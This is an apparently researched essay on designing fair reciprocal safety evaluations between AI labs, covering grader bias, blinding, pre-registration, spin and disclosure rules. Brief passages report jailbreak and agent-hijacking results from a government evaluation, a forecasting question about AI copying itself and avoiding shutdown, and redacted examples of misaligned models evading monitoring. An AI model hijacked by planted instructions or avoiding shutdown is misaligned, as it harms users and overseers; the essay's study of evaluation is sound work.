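No formula can correct the results of a grader that reports no failures at all. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of customer-service transcripts with a reported failure rate of zero, and nobody could work out the true rate without human checks. Two lenient labs might be happy with such a grader, so people should also read a sample of the answers it passed.

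### Hiding names and comparing graders

The labs should hide which model wrote each answer, which is easy to do, but this will not remove most self-preference. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. The graders were evidently responding to something in the answers, such as style or formatting. The arbiter could remove the models' names from the transcripts and give all the transcripts the same layout. Having another model rewrite the answers would hide more, but it could change their content, so human graders should still read the originals. Human graders may also recognise a model's style, so the arbiter can ask them to guess which model wrote each answer and can report how often they were right.

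Grading every answer with both labs' models makes favouritism visible. Suppose Lab A's grader fails 6% of Model A's answers and 11% of Model B's, while Lab B's grader fails 9% of Model A's and 8% of Model B's. Each grader favours its own lab's model, and publishing all four figures shows readers by how much. Averaging the two graders' results gives failure rates of 7.5% for Model A and 9.5% for Model B, but this cancels the bias only if both graders are equally biased, and Ansari and colleagues found a ninefold range in bias. Adding graders from other developers helps, although Pombal and colleagues found that even a panel drawn from five model families reduced self-preference without eliminating it.

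The labs should also report how often the two graders agree, in a form that allows for chance. If each grader flagged 5% of answers at random, they would agree 90.5% of the time, because both would pass most answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With 95% observed agreement, kappa would be (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or only about 0.47. Even perfect agreement would not prove the graders were right, since both could miss the same failures.

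People should then settle the disagreements. If the graders disagree about 5% of 2,000 transcripts, people would read those 100 and a random sample of the rest. These readers should not work for either lab or know which grader gave which verdict. They will sometimes disagree too. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, two trained researchers chose the same verdict for only 266 of 400 pairs of answers. The labs could report unresolved cases separately, much as Qwen3Guard labels requests "controversial" when reasonable policies would treat them differently.

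### Checking welcome and unwelcome results equally

Correcting the grader's mistakes about only one model would widen the false gap. If Lab A's staff reread the 69 Model A answers that the grader flagged in the example's 1,000 trials and correctly cleared 19, Model A's failure rate would fall to 5% while Model B's stayed at 12.6%, and the gap would grow from 5.7 points to 7.6. So the plan should require the same checks on both models. Reviewers should also read some of the answers that the grader passed, because rereading only flagged answers can lower a failure rate but never raise it.

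Physicists prevent this kind of selective checking with blind analysis, in which they hide the result from themselves until they have finished the analysis. In the Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab, which measured the magnetism of a subatomic particle, two people outside the collaboration secretly altered the frequency of the clock that timed the measurements. The physicists could look for errors and refine their methods, but they could not tell whether a change moved the result towards the answer they hoped for. They learned the true frequency only after agreeing that the analysis was complete.

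The arbiter can hide the models' names behind codes that are shuffled separately for each of the 100 bank scripts, so that "Model X" is sometimes Model A and sometimes Model B. This is stronger than giving each model one fixed code, because staff who know that Model A refuses more often might soon work out which code is which. With shuffled codes, staff can still test their software, deal with broken transcripts and settle the exclusion rules, but they can't learn which model did better from the overall difference between X and Y. Once both labs have approved the analysis, the arbiter restores the real names and runs it once. If someone later finds an error, the labs can correct it and publish both versions.

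Blinding the analysis does not correct an unfair test or a biased grader. It also works only if nobody sees the results early, so the lab that runs the test would have to send the grader's verdicts straight to the arbiter.

### Who keeps the transcripts

Anyone checking the grading later needs the original records, because a grader may return a different verdict when rerun on the same request. The labs should save every transcript with its verdict, the grader's version and instructions, the human labels, and any later change with the reason for it. Zhu and Zhang logged each request and reply as it happened, computed a hash of every file, and kept the batches they had abandoned. But nobody can tell from the hashes whether a lab left out a batch before computing them.

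A third party should hold the full logs and receive them during the test. Lab A could send its requests to Model B through an account controlled by the third party, which would record every reply before Lab A sees it. Lab B could then compare the number of requests in the log with the number its own servers received from that account. This would not catch tests that Lab A ran through other accounts, but it would stop Lab A from quietly dropping runs made through the third party's account.

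The third party would need rules on who can read the logs, since they may contain dangerous instructions or reasoning that a lab considers confidential. It could let approved researchers examine the logs on its own premises and publish only the error counts. The agreement should also say how long the third party keeps the logs. Keeping them for several years would let outsiders regrade the same answers with a more accurate grader.

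## Agreeing in advance what the results will mean and how to describe them

Lab A and Lab B can agree on every test, setting and grade and still disagree about what the scores mean. Suppose Model A leaks a customer's data in 1% of trials and Model B in 3%. Lab A can accurately write that Model B leaks three times as often, while Lab B can accurately write that its model protected the customer in 97% of trials. The labs could avoid much of this dispute by agreeing before the test what they could claim from each possible result. Neuroscientists have tried this on a large scale in an experiment on consciousness.

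### Two theories of consciousness, one experiment

The Cogitate consortium compared two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to the broadcast. According to integrated information theory (IIT), consciousness is a network's capacity to influence itself. IIT's proponents expect to find the relevant network mainly at the back of the cortex.

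Stanislas Dehaene represented the workspace theory, and Giulio Tononi, Christof Koch and Melanie Boly represented IIT. Three researchers committed to neither theory, Lucia Melloni, Liad Mudrik and Michael Pitts, led the project. Proponents of both theories helped write its published plan, *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023). The two sides and the consortium registered the predictions, the criteria for passing and failing, and the interpretation of each outcome.

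*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the results. The consortium recorded brain activity from 256 people, using one of three methods for each person, so a failure in all three would be hard to blame on one method. Functional MRI, used with 120 people, locates activity well but follows it slowly. Magnetoencephalography, used with 102, is fast but blurs neighbouring areas. Electrodes inside the skull, used with 34 epilepsy patients, are fast and precise but cover only the places the patients' doctors chose.

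Participants saw faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and facing left, right or forward. They had to spot a few rare targets, so most images required no response. The researchers looked for traces of each image in the brain.

| Question | Workspace prediction | IIT prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read what a person sees? | Prefrontal cortex | Best at the back, with nothing added by prefrontal cortex | Both areas revealed the type of image. The back clearly revealed its orientation, but prefrontal cortex mostly did not |
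| How does the brain keep an image in mind while it stays on screen? | A prefrontal burst when the image appears and another when it vanishes | Activity at the back that lasts as long as the image | None of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both bursts. At the back, 25 of 657 electrodes tracked the duration |
| Which areas synchronise? | Prefrontal and image-specific areas, briefly | Areas at the back, throughout | Neither pattern appeared on the registered measure |

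The criteria were lenient because a theory could pass a prediction with evidence from just one feature of the images. IIT passed its prediction about duration even though information about a face's orientation faded from the back of the cortex after half a second.

The consortium also tried to keep the proponents away from the data. It tuned the MRI and magnetoencephalography analyses on a third of the participants, registered the final methods, and ran them on the other two thirds. But the separation was incomplete. The consortium's website, ARC-COGITATE, lists Boly as both a proponent of IIT and the lead investigator at the Wisconsin site, which recorded some of the electrode data.

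### How each side took its failures

The workspace theory's most serious failure was the missing burst when an image vanished. Ferrante and colleagues argued that weak instruments probably weren't the cause, because prefrontal cortex responded strongly when the same images appeared, and the analysis found the predicted double burst in ten electrodes elsewhere in the brain. IIT's most serious failure was the lack of lasting synchrony at the back of the cortex. That failure is easier to question, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in prefrontal cortex.

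IIT's proponents acknowledged that their prediction about synchrony had failed, but suggested that it might be wrong only about the frequency of the brain waves, and that the electrodes were too sparse to test it. They also complained that the team had loosened the registered rule for choosing electrodes by admitting those active in any one of three time windows instead of all three. Ferrante and colleagues disclosed the change and said that restricting the analysis to activated electrodes gave similar results.

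The same proponents concluded that the results corroborated their overall claim about the back of the cortex. They relied partly on the first prediction, about where in the brain researchers can read what a person sees. But the registered document had classed that prediction as non-critical for IIT. Its success should not count for much if its failure would have done little to weaken the theory.

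*Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later paper on measuring consciousness, notes that the workspace theory's proponents published a separate reading of the data. The electrode data did fit the theory's prediction when the consortium tried a second, exploratory measure of connectivity. Ferrante and colleagues also raised the possibility that the theory could hold in a narrower form, in which prefrontal cortex broadcasts categories such as "face" but not details such as orientation. They said this might mean redefining the role of prefrontal cortex in consciousness.

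In September 2023, about three months after the consortium presented its results in New York, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter that called IIT pseudoscience. They objected to news coverage that treated IIT as a leading theory, and argued that the experiment had not tested IIT's core claims. The letter could not change the score, since the two sides had fixed the predictions and criteria long before, but it did challenge the link between the predictions and the theory. Ferrante and colleagues conceded that the mathematical or computational cores of both theories are difficult to test directly. A proponent could therefore give up the claim about a brain area and keep the core.

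The advance commitments still helped a good deal, because neither side could deny having made the prediction it failed, and much of the remaining argument concerned matters that another experiment could check, such as electrode coverage. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, including Koch and Tononi, have since set out plans for tests in monkeys and mice in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2026). In animals, researchers can put electrodes where the theories require them.

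The commitments did not produce a winner. The two sides had given some predictions more weight than others, but had no formula for combining the results. Ferrante and colleagues invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves, and called for a formal way to do it. Lab A and Lab B will have the same problem if Model A does better on three tests and Model B on the other three. They should either write down a formula beforehand or promise not to name an overall winner. They should also set a minimum sample size for each test to count, such as 300 usable scripts out of 400, so that the loser cannot decide afterwards that the sample was too small.

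### Forecasters who hardly moved

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies ways to improve predictions, brought together people who disagreed about whether, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Unlike the consciousness researchers, they had no experiment to argue about. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reported the outcome in 2024.

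Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The other eleven, including safety researchers, were worried about AI. Over eight weeks they read background material, argued online and held moderated video calls in which each summarised the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

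| Group | Median forecast at the start | Median forecast at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |

Even the drop from 25% to 20% had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

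Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their minds about 2100. A consistent forecaster's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates that would follow each answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a worried participant who sees a 20% chance of a reassuring answer:

25% = (0.20 × 6.2%) + (0.80 × 29.7%)

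One of the best questions for narrowing the disagreement between the two groups was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The reassuring answer would lower one forecaster's estimate by almost 19 points, but the more likely answer would raise it by about 5. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer was expected to reduce a gap of 22.7 points by only about 1.2. The Forecasting Research Institute noted in its summary that this is partly a matter of logic, because if one question were likely to settle a large disagreement, the two sides would already disagree less.

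Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence that the groups had not simply misunderstood each other, since each could summarise the other's case well. Disagreements about the next few years did not explain most of the gap either. The groups disagreed more about the longer term, including how soon AI would far surpass people and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument, while the worried group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out others. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with medians of 30% and 40% for a broader set of very bad outcomes.

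The project involved 22 people selected because they disagreed strongly, so it can't show how most people would respond to such a debate. Later evidence hasn't given either side an obvious reason to change its view. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 short-term questions from an earlier tournament, it found that superforecasters and specialists had done equally well overall, and both had underestimated AI progress.

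"Which model is safer?" resembles the question about 2100, because two labs can accept every score and still answer it differently. The interpretations the labs record before each test would reveal this disagreement. If Lab B would call Model B the safer choice for banks whether it leaked data in 1% of trials or 10%, the test may still inform customers, but it won't settle the labs' dispute. In that case, the labs should limit their joint conclusions to what happened in the test.

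### How medical papers describe disappointing results

Medical researchers have studied a kind of framing they call "spin", in which a paper makes a treatment sound beneficial although the main comparison showed no significant difference, whether or not the writers meant to mislead. *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (Boutron et al., 2010) examined 72 trial reports published in December 2006 for spin.

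| Part of the paper | Reports with spin |
|---|---|
| Title | 13 (18%) |
| Conclusions of the abstract | 42 (58%) |
| Results section of the main text | 21 (29%) |
| Conclusions of the main text | 36 (50%) |

Spin was twice as common in the abstract's conclusions as in the main text's results section. Busy readers are likely to see the abstract but may never reach the results, so a rule about wording matters most in the summary.

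Reviews of other fields have also found spin, at different rates. *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* found it in 40 of 51 abstracts of trials with non-significant main results (78%). *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials*, a 2026 review of trials for a blood cancer, found it in 25 of 71 (35%). The reviewers used different criteria, so the gap does not show that one field reports its results more honestly than the other. The myeloma review found no case in which a team had switched its analysis, yet reports of 20 trials described unfavourable results in optimistic language, such as "encouraging", so a team can follow its plan and still spin the result.

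In an experiment published in 2014, Boutron and colleagues tested whether spin misleads readers. They gave 300 clinicians abstracts of cancer trials with null main results, some with spin and some rewritten without it. Clinicians who read the spun versions rated the treatment about 0.7 points more beneficial on a ten-point scale. The effect was modest, but these readers had published trials themselves, and a bank manager choosing between two AI models may know much less about reading test results.

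*Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin* lists the types of spin that Boutron's team identified, which two labs could easily turn into rules. One is claiming that two treatments are equivalent because the difference between them was not significant. In the bank test, Lab B would do this if it announced that the models were equally safe after a test too small to tell. Another is playing down the main result and stressing a favourable secondary one. Lab A would do this if Model A leaked as often as Model B overall and its press release mentioned only the callers who pretended to be relatives.

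### The US government's evaluation of DeepSeek

A US government evaluation shows how a report's wording can depart from its findings when the developer being tested has no part in the report. On 30 September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published tests comparing three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with three OpenAI models and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. CAISI sells no models, but its tasks include helping to secure American leadership in AI, so it was not neutral between the United States and China.

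NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. It also found that, with a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

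The jailbreaking gap is so wide that the wording hardly matters. The hijacking figure needs more careful wording, because "12 times" could mean 6% against 0.5% or 60% against 5%, and the announcement gives neither rate. The cost claim is weaker still. NIST used a heading that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, then reported that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified that model as GPT-5 mini. The finding is useful to a buyer considering GPT-5 mini, but it does not show that American models are generally cheaper.

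The announcement also quoted the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, who said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". It included no response from DeepSeek. Some press reports went further than NIST. Tom's Hardware wrote that the American models had won all the tests, while NIST had written "almost every benchmark". It also wrote that the American models cost around 35% less to operate, as if this were true of all of them.

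*The Demonization of DeepSeek*, an essay critical of the evaluation, accused NIST of turning open science into a security scare. It pointed out that the report contained no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or data theft in DeepSeek's models. NIST had not claimed to find any. In its simulation, agents sent out login credentials because the testers had hijacked them. But a reader who sees "security shortcomings" beside a warning about foreign AI could easily think that the models steal data by themselves. The criticism of the framing is therefore fair, though it doesn't refute the measurements. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, adds that CAISI ran the models from downloaded weights instead of using the vendor's own service, so the results may not apply to customers of that service if it has extra filters.

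CAISI's later reports were more careful in some respects. When it evaluated DeepSeek V4 in May 2026, CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, presented the ones DeepSeek had chosen alongside its own, and reported that V4 was cheaper than similar models. V4 scored 74% on a public software engineering benchmark, against 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and 44% against 78% on a private one that CAISI had built. Without an advance commitment, an evaluator could have seen these scores first and then chosen whether to report a gap of 7 points or 34.

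### A table of permitted conclusions

Before testing, Lab A and Lab B can draw up a table that links each possible result to a conclusion. They first need to agree on the smallest difference worth reporting. Otherwise, they might report a trivial difference because a large test made it statistically significant, or dismiss a serious one because the test was too small to detect it reliably. For example, if several banks tell the labs that three extra leaks per 100 fraudulent calls would affect their choice of model, the labs could set the threshold at 3 percentage points.

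Their original plan for the bank test had only 100 scripts. In the worked example, the difference between the models then had a standard error of 2 points, so the 95% confidence interval reached almost 4 points either side of the result. No interval that wide can fit between −3 and +3, and the labs could never conclude that the models were practically equal. With the same variation between scripts, 400 scripts would be enough:

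standard error = 20 / √400 = 1 point

The interval now extends about 2 points on either side. If the models are equal, the test has about a 70% chance of showing that any difference is below 3 points. The larger test requires writing 300 more scripts and, at ten runs per script and one cent a run, costs $40 per model.

In the table, a positive difference means Model B leaked more often. If the difference is negative, the labs swap the models' names. The examples assume a standard error of 1 point.

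| Result | Example, with 95% interval | Both labs may write | Neither lab may write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole interval above 3 points | 6 (4 to 8) | Model B leaked more often, by enough to matter to a bank | Model B is unsafe |
| Whole interval above zero, with 3 points inside it | 4 (2 to 6) | Model B leaked more often, but perhaps not by enough to matter | The models did equally well |
| Whole interval between −3 and 3 points | 0.5 (−1.5 to 2.5) | Any difference was too small to matter | Model A protects data better |
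| Interval includes zero and extends beyond 3 points | 1.5 (−0.5 to 3.5) | The test could not tell which model leaks more | The models are equally safe, or there was a trend in Model A's favour |
| Fewer than 300 usable scripts, or over 5% of either model's trials failed | None | The test gave no valid comparison | Anything about which model did better |
| A model leaked in more than 0.5% of trials | Model A 1%, Model B 3% | Both models failed the agreed standard | Any comparison that omits the failure |

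The last row applies in addition to whichever of the others fits. In the quarrel at the start of this section, Model A leaked in 1% of trials and Model B in 3%. With a standard error of 1 point, the interval for the difference runs from just above zero to just under 4 points. The labs would have to write that Model B leaked more often, perhaps not by enough to matter, and that both models failed. Lab A could not present this result as evidence that Model A is safe, and Lab B could not report that Model B avoided leaks in 97% of trials without mentioning that it failed.

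A table cannot make up for badly chosen thresholds. Two lenient labs could set the smallest difference that matters at 10 points and the failure standard at 5%, then truthfully report that both models passed and did not differ by enough to matter. The labs should therefore publish the thresholds and the reasons for them before the test, so that banks and regulators can object.

### The summary, the reply and the press release

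The arbiter should write the summary, using the sentences in the table and presenting the tests in the plan's order. In 2025 OpenAI could begin its summary with Claude's refusals because nothing fixed the order. The arbiter should ask both labs to approve the summary, but neither should be able to block it. If Lab B has not pointed to a factual error within, say, ten days, the arbiter's version stands. The arbiter should also keep every draft so an outsider can later check whether the labs traded deletions.

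Lab B may accept the wording and still think the test was unrealistic. It should be able to say so in the same document, directly after the finding. Ferrante and colleagues planned a discussion in three parts, the first by the consortium and then one by each side. But the proponents' replies are in the supplementary material, where readers of only the main article will miss them. Labs could adapt the layout of CAISI's July 2026 assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which quotes a claim made for the model and places a "CAISI Comment" directly beneath it. That layout gives the evaluator the last word, so Lab A and Lab B would reverse it and put the evaluated lab's comment under the evaluator's finding.

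The labs should fix the length of replies in advance, perhaps at 200 words per test, and label any new analysis in a reply as exploratory. The arbiter could mark any objection that a lab had already raised while the scripts were in draft.

The rules also have to cover executives and sales teams, who could claim more than a joint report supports, as Lutnick did with CAISI's measurements. For a period set in the contract, any public statement by either lab about the results, including advertisements and executives' posts, should use the approved sentences and link to the full document. If a lab breaks this rule, the arbiter should publish a correction, and the lab should have to display it wherever the original claim appeared. The labs cannot control what journalists write, but they can give them a short approved summary of the models and versions tested and the size of the difference. Each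 lab can also agree to ask for a correction when an article exaggerates in its favour.

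## Publishing every result, including the unwelcome ones

Rules about wording cover only the results the labs publish. If Lab A runs nine tests and reports six, it can describe all six in the approved sentences and still mislead its readers. In economic research on disclosure, whether a seller volunteers bad news about a product depends largely on whether buyers know the seller has something to reveal.

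### Why silence should look bad

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in separate papers in 1981 that a seller who can prove a product's quality will reveal it, even when it is poor. Suppose Lab A has a safety score for Model A between 0 (worst) and 100 (best), with every score equally likely. It can publish the score or stay silent, but it can't publish a false one.

Readers who see no score might start by assuming the average, 50. Lab A would then publish any score above 50. Readers who realise this will conclude that a silent lab has a score between 0 and 50, or 25 on average. Lab A would then gain by publishing any score above 25, which lowers readers' estimate of a silent lab's score to 12.5. The same reasoning repeats until only a lab with a score of zero has nothing to gain from publishing.

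Economists call this process unravelling. It works only if publishing costs nothing, readers know that the lab has a score, and they assume that an unpublished score is bad.

Milgrom and John Roberts relaxed the last of these conditions in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). They showed that even unsophisticated readers can learn the truth if well-informed parties with opposed interests compete to persuade them. Suppose both labs have Model B's score. Lab B will publish it if it is high, and Lab A will publish it if it is low. Readers don't have to interpret silence, because one of the labs always gains by publishing the score.

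This is a good argument for letting rivals test each other, but it assumes that both labs have the score and are free to publish it. In an exchange, the evaluating lab may be the only one with the graded results. The argument also fails when both labs prefer silence, for instance about a flaw their models share.

### When readers don't know whether a result exists

Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) identifies another problem. Lab A may have published no jailbreak score because the score was bad or because it never ran the test. Readers can't tell which, and a lab that has no result can't easily prove that it has none.

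Let p be the probability that Lab A has a result. It will hide any score below some cut-off c, and at the cut-off it gains nothing either way, so c must equal the score that readers infer from silence:

c = [(1 − p) × 50 + p × (c/100) × (c/2)] / [(1 − p) + p × (c/100)]

The first term in the top line stands for labs with no result, whose models would score 50 on average. The second stands for labs hiding a score below c, which averages c/2. The solution is:

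c = 100 × √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

| Probability that a result exists | Scores that stay hidden |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Below about 41 |
| 0.9 | Below about 24 |
| 0.99 | Below about 9 |
| 1 | None |

When p is 0.5, half of all labs have no result, and about another 21% are hiding results that average 21. The two groups together average about 41, so a lab with a score of 35 does better by staying silent and being mistaken for a lab that never ran the test.

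A public register of every test run would raise p to 1 and lower the cut-off to zero. The register would have to be complete, because a lab could still hide its worst scores if readers were only 99% sure that a result existed.

A lab that wants its rival to look bad would instead hide its high scores. At a probability of 0.5, Lab A would hide Model B's scores above about 59. If Lab B also held those scores and could publish them, it would release any above 50, while Lab A would release any below 50. Readers could then take silence to mean that no result existed. Giving the evaluated lab a copy of every graded result, with permission to publish it, would therefore partly substitute for a register.

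Publishing may also harm a lab. Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) considers a firm that gives competitors something valuable whenever it reveals information. If publishing hurts Lab A as much as losing 5 points would, and readers know it has a score, it will hide any score below 10. With a score of exactly 10, publishing would raise readers' estimate from 5 to 10, which only offsets the harm. A lab with a real trade secret can therefore hide a poor result, because readers can't be sure which of the two it is protecting.

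### Readers who trust silence too much

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested whether people are as sceptical as the theory assumes. In their laboratory game, one player saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a second player or say nothing, but could not lie. The second player then guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was higher, and the second when it was more accurate.

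Everyone knew that the first player had a number, so Dye's problem didn't arise. The first player usually showed high numbers but often withheld low ones. When the second player saw no number, their guess was too high on average, so withholding helped the first player. Second players' guesses improved with repeated feedback about the hidden numbers.

A bank choosing an AI supplier has more at stake than the players did and may be more suspicious. But it rarely learns what a developer left out, so it gets little of the feedback that helped the players. It also has to notice that a test is missing, whereas the players could see when the other person had said nothing.

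A register deters labs from hiding low scores less effectively if some customers are credulous. Suppose half of Lab A's customers assume that an unpublished score is 50, while the other half correctly infer how low it is likely to be. Even if the register lists every test, Lab A will hide scores below about 33, because that is the average of the credulous half's estimate of 50 and the sceptical half's estimate of about 17. The labs should therefore require each other to publish every registered result, and not rely on customers to penalise a lab for withholding one. If a result is missing, the arbiter should state in the summary that the lab ran the test and withheld the score.

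### What outside evaluators may publish

Anthropic and OpenAI have had to settle similar questions with outside evaluators. Reuters reported on 13 October 2026, citing two people who knew about the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what these evaluators could publish. According to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, they wanted strict control until at least 5 October. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without the company editing them, and OpenAI had said much the same.

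The companies worried that evaluators working inside them could take trade secrets to rivals. Proposals included having company staff watch the evaluators and barring an evaluator from working at two labs at once. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, reached their own findings and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports and usually removed only secret details. The account of the negotiations depends on two anonymous sources, but the companies' replies confirm that both kept some control over the reports.

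Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced that it was giving staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. It wanted evaluators to see that material and publish reasoned conclusions instead.

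Akinai (2026), in a Japanese-language report on METR's access, describes three levels of evaluator. Those at the lowest level need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the upper two, including METR at the highest, do not need approval, but Anthropic can require them to remove information in certain categories. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of these categories.

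OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four evaluators: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish their own reports, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Two of the four have described their terms in detail: Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo, whose description Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

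| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company can have removed | Material in categories fixed beforehand | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Other limits | METR generally doesn't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No published results about models used only inside OpenAI | No findings based on talks with employees unless OpenAI confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently |
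| What the evaluator can say about the limits | What access it had, and whether it thought a removal was justified | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions | How redactions affected its conclusions, and whether OpenAI declined to confirm something |

All three evaluators are allowed to tell readers when the limits mattered. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the pilot. In Dye's terms, the right stops a company from hiding that a result exists, even if the company can hide the result itself.

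Transluce will also give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than the managers who requested the cuts will see what was cut. OpenAI told NPR that no standards existed yet for such assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

### What redaction has hidden so far

The clearest example of redaction is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. METR disclosed the redactions at the top of the report and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

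*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes METR's view that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them on commercial grounds.

Brinsa also compares the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and wrote that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence matched the central estimate but gave readers little idea of how close the figure was to two.

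Another part of the same risk report concerned misaligned models. According to Akinai, the private version included examples of worrying behaviour and of how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. After reading them, METR thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested and recommended that Anthropic publish four of the redacted items.

In both cases, the missing material would have made readers more concerned. Anthropic may have removed it for another reason, since a detailed account of a monitoring failure could help an attacker. But readers of a redacted report have little reason to assume that the hidden parts would, on average, leave their opinion unchanged.

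Evaluators have still published unwelcome findings. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as negative. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of other evidence. It released both its original review and a version updated for the corrections it expected Anthropic to make, so readers could see what had been wrong.

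METR's October review of the section on misaligned models is also reassuring in one respect. METR had accepted the work under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Readers know only from METR's own disclosure that Anthropic used neither power, and that METR changed some wording and improved its experiments before publication without altering its conclusions.

### Which secrets an exchange could expose

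The trade-secret argument is weaker in a reciprocal evaluation than it is for an embedded evaluator, who sees unreleased models and training data that a rival would like to have. Lab A tests Model B through a public API and has the results before they are published, so redacting Model B's failure rate would hide it from customers and other competitors but not from Lab A. Lab B could still have good reason to protect its model's full reasoning or the design of its filters, and Lab A may want to keep its prompts private.

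Dangerous information is as serious a concern in reciprocal evaluations as in any others. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department, recommends as much transparency as possible but advises evaluators to withhold datasets with dangerous contents, attack methods that would help malicious users, and test questions that developers might train on. Evaluators can instead describe how they built and checked a dataset and provide invented examples. The guidance also distinguishes what evaluators should tell the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer, which may need full details to fix its model.

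An ordinary failure rate belongs to none of these three categories. Lab A and Lab B could therefore agree to always publish the scores, the numbers of trials and the approved conclusions, and to redact only prompts, transcripts and technical details. Fraudsters could use a very bad jailbreak score to choose a model, even without the prompts. That risk may justify a short delay while the lab repairs the model, but not permanent secrecy.

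### Five rules and what they cost

Each lab would enter every test, including pilots, in a register before the first trial. The entry would give the model's version, the planned number of trials and a hash of the sealed prompts. The lab would later record whether it had finished or abandoned the test, and why. Readers could then see when a result was missing and allow for the number of tests when judging the most striking score.

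The register would show a competitor which risks the other lab takes seriously. If it became public before the tests, the evaluated lab would also have time to train for them, but the arbiter can prevent this by keeping it private until the results come out. An abandoned test may look suspicious even if a software fault caused it, so the arbiter would have to check the logs. The register would also not include any test that a lab ran secretly through another account, even if the contract forbade it.

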